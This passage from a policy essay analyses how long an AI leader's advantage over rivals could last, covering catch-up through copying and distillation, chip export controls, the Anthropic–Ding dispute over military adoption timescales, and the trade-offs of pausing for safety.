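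The follower caught up in about 20% of the simulations, whether the head start was 3 months or 24. The length of the head start had more effect on how far ahead the leader could get. When investment responded quickly, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 46% of simulations with a 3-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. In the remaining simulations, where the follower neither caught up nor fell that far behind, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

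Self-improvement was present in 96% of the 100-fold cases, which took about ten years on average. At that pace, relative income doubles every 18 months, which requires a growth advantage of about 59% a year.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself uniformly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so the gap widened by assumption in five eighths of the simulations. The upper limit rests on the assumption, among others, that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the leader's extra progress in software, a share nobody has measured. The model also leaves out wars and alliances, and it treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, with none of the weak links that Jones describes. It is better evidence about which causes matter than about how likely they are. In the simulations, the length of the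 lead mattered less than whether the leader's advantage reinforced itself.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong campaign to restrict the leader's chips and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement, but in only 12% of cases with it.

### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, rivals have matched each new AI capability within months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Graylin puts the gap at two or three months, which is below Epoch AI's minimum. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026.

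*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by SemiAnalysis, shows that the gap between the leading AI company and its rivals widens and narrows in a cycle that averages don't show. One company jumps ahead, and the others work out how it did so and catch up before the next jump. In December 2024, for example, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a set of benchmarks where GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, scored 95.5.

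Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind the frontier in computer security, where a new capability may be quickest to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of 4 to 7 months from Britain's AI Security Institute. If a government's hackers need one month to start using a new model, a lag of 6 or 7 months gives them 5 or 6 months of exclusive use.

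Rivals catch up partly by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Ideas spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a rival that learns the method still has to train its own model, which might take three months.

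A rival can go further with distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil an earlier reasoning model. But copying helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake.

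Falling prices also shorten the wait. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford the same performance about 11 months later. The rate varies considerably by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

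Many customers don't need the most advanced model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI points out, so the ranking exaggerates the Chinese share. Even so, cheap competition arrives within a few months, which leaves a leader little time to earn monopoly profits and reinvest them as the leading-sector account predicts.

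### What rivals cannot copy

Computing power is much harder to copy than a training method. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, mainly because China cannot yet make enough of the fast memory they need or print circuits that are fine enough. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

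Chinese developers make up part of this shortage by smuggling chips and renting data centres abroad. Even so, a rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies, so it would still have less power. The difference would matter little for designing one weapon, but a great deal for replacing millions of office workers.

The leader can also keep its best model to itself. Epoch AI's comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so they miss any system that a company uses only internally. A rival cannot distil a model it has no access to, and may not even know what the model can do. Anthropic's recent acceleration barely showed in its public models, so the true frontier lead may be some months longer than the public one. But a company that withholds a model gives up revenue it needs to pay for the next one.

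A lead measured in months can also become more valuable without getting longer. If the leader is progressing twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a seven-month lead now represents as much progress as a 14-month lead once did.

### Anthropic's scenarios and Ding's reply

The sharpest dispute over these times began in May 2026 with Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper that sets out two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip export controls, closes the loopholes and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. In 2028, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is growing. In the second, the United States does nothing more, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by adopting them faster in its economy, armed forces and hacking units.

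In the paper, Anthropic describes a contest with no finish line, rather than one that the first country to reach a milestone wins for good. It says China could make up for having less intelligent AI by adopting it more effectively and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic still ranks intelligence as the most important front, and expects governments to field new military capabilities within weeks.

Jeffrey Ding replied in ChinAI about two weeks later, rejecting that timescale because electricity had been slow to change armed forces. He also noted that Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's date was now 2028. He cited China's diffusion deficit against the claim that it would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good.

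Anthropic makes a strong case that a shortage of computing power holds China back, and Epoch AI's estimates support it. Its forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is much less well supported. That forecast depends on new policies working, and although the gap has been as wide as 14 months since 2023, it averaged seven months while export controls were already in force.

Anthropic's best evidence for the claim about weeks comes from software. In April it gave selected partners access to its model Mythos Preview. One of them, the maker of the Firefox web browser, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Epoch AI found that attackers could also use GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. These cases show that conversion can be very fast in computer security, but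 also that a lead there doesn't last, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

The evidence for armed forces as a whole supports Ding. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for secret work, and that it reportedly planned its recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model. If both times are typical, even a 12-month lead would end before most American units could use the new model. A government at war might skip the certification, but it would still have to train people and adapt its equipment.

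Armies were slow to electrify, but this is weaker evidence against a small group quickly turning an AI lead into a military advantage, because a better dynamo could not cripple an enemy's power grid, as advanced AI might. One of Ding's readers objected that the reply gives only one sentence to the possibility of self-improvement. Ding's evidence for the diffusion deficit comes mostly from ordinary businesses, so we can infer little from it about how quickly the Chinese state could equip a hacking unit.

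Amodei makes a bolder claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential* than his company does in its paper. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than any gap so far and longer than the lead Anthropic hopes to secure. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to produce several centuries of progress in weapons in those three years, and factories would then have to build the weapons.

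### What the timescale means for chip controls

Ding argues that the value of export controls depends on when AI starts to affect national power. Controls slow China now, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry and rearrange its supply chains to avoid future controls. If AI makes little difference to national power for ten years or more, the case for controls now is weaker, because the early delay matters less and China has more time to make itself less vulnerable to them.

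According to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei, export controls should have a large effect until about 2030, but their effect after that is uncertain. They would be very valuable if holding the most advanced AI became decisive in 2028. If that happened in 2040, China would have had ten years after 2030 to develop its own chips.

Anthropic answers that China began investing heavily in chips before the controls, and that its industry shows little sign of catching up. Graylin thinks the controls have clearly sped that industry up, although its products remain one or two generations behind. Both could be right, since China's chip industry could grow faster than it would have without the controls and still fall further behind Nvidia.

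Even if AI spreads slowly, there is still some case for export controls, because an economy needs chips to run AI as well as to train it. Under Ding's theory, a chip shortage would matter a good deal if it slowed adoption across Chinese industry. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

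A government can decide whether to keep the controls without being sure about the timescale. Suppose it judges that they would do five times as much good if AI became decisive soon as harm if it did not. The controls are then worth keeping if the chance of AI becoming decisive soon is above one in six. So someone who thinks Ding is probably right about diffusion could still support them, but someone who is almost certain he is right could not.

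### What it would cost to slow down

The length of a leader's lead and the time conversion takes also determine what the leader gives up if it pauses for safety. If it is seven months ahead and pauses for three months while its rivals carry on, its lead falls to four months. If conversion takes three months, its period of exclusive power shrinks from four months to one. If conversion takes ten years, it would have had no such period even without the pause, which only delays the start of conversion by three months.

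A pause may set the leader back less than it first appears, because rivals who depend on copying have less to copy while the leader stands still. But they could use the time to develop their own methods, and a pause at one company does not stop the others in the same country.

Experts disagree about how many rivals there will be. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. Of the respondents, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 54% expected the ability to have spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle of the scale between these two outcomes.

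Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64. The older group made up 41% of those who gave their age, so a younger sample would probably have reversed the overall result. Respondents were mostly members of the Council or of similar institutes, 84% were based in North America, and only 39% said they were familiar with the technical side of AI. The survey is therefore better evidence of how divided foreign-policy circles are than of what will happen.

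It also asked about the number of actors, not how far ahead any of them would be. A world in which the United States and China had equally advanced AI would count as concentrated, although neither would have a decisive advantage.

If those who expect diffusion are right, a leader would give up little lasting power by pausing, because dozens of others would soon have matched it. But its pause would also do little for safety, since any of the others could build the dangerous system instead. Open-weight models add to the danger because users can remove their safeguards. Governments would then do better to spend on defences against misuse than to rely on restraint at a few companies.

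If frontier AI stays with two or three actors, one that pauses alone may give up much more, particularly if conversion is fast. But with so few actors, an agreement to slow down together would be easier to reach and check, and it would keep the competitors in the same order. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show that shared catastrophic risks could make such cooperation worthwhile even for rivals.

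Anthropic argues that a large lead makes it easier to be cautious, while a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly. A company with an 18-month lead can certainly devote three months to safety more easily than one with a four-month lead. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a theoretical study by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams keep their capabilities secret, adding competitors raises the danger at low levels of capability but lowers it at higher ones. A large lead also doesn't make caution likely, since a leader that expects to win everything has a strong reason to hurry.

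That expectation can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that states will race recklessly if they believe the first to reach human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that countries become resilient enough to withstand a rival's temporary lead, much as nuclear powers made their forces able to survive a first strike. This resilience lengthens the leader's conversion time, because an opponent with well-defended networks and weapons takes longer to overpower. Both sides would also have less to lose by slowing down.
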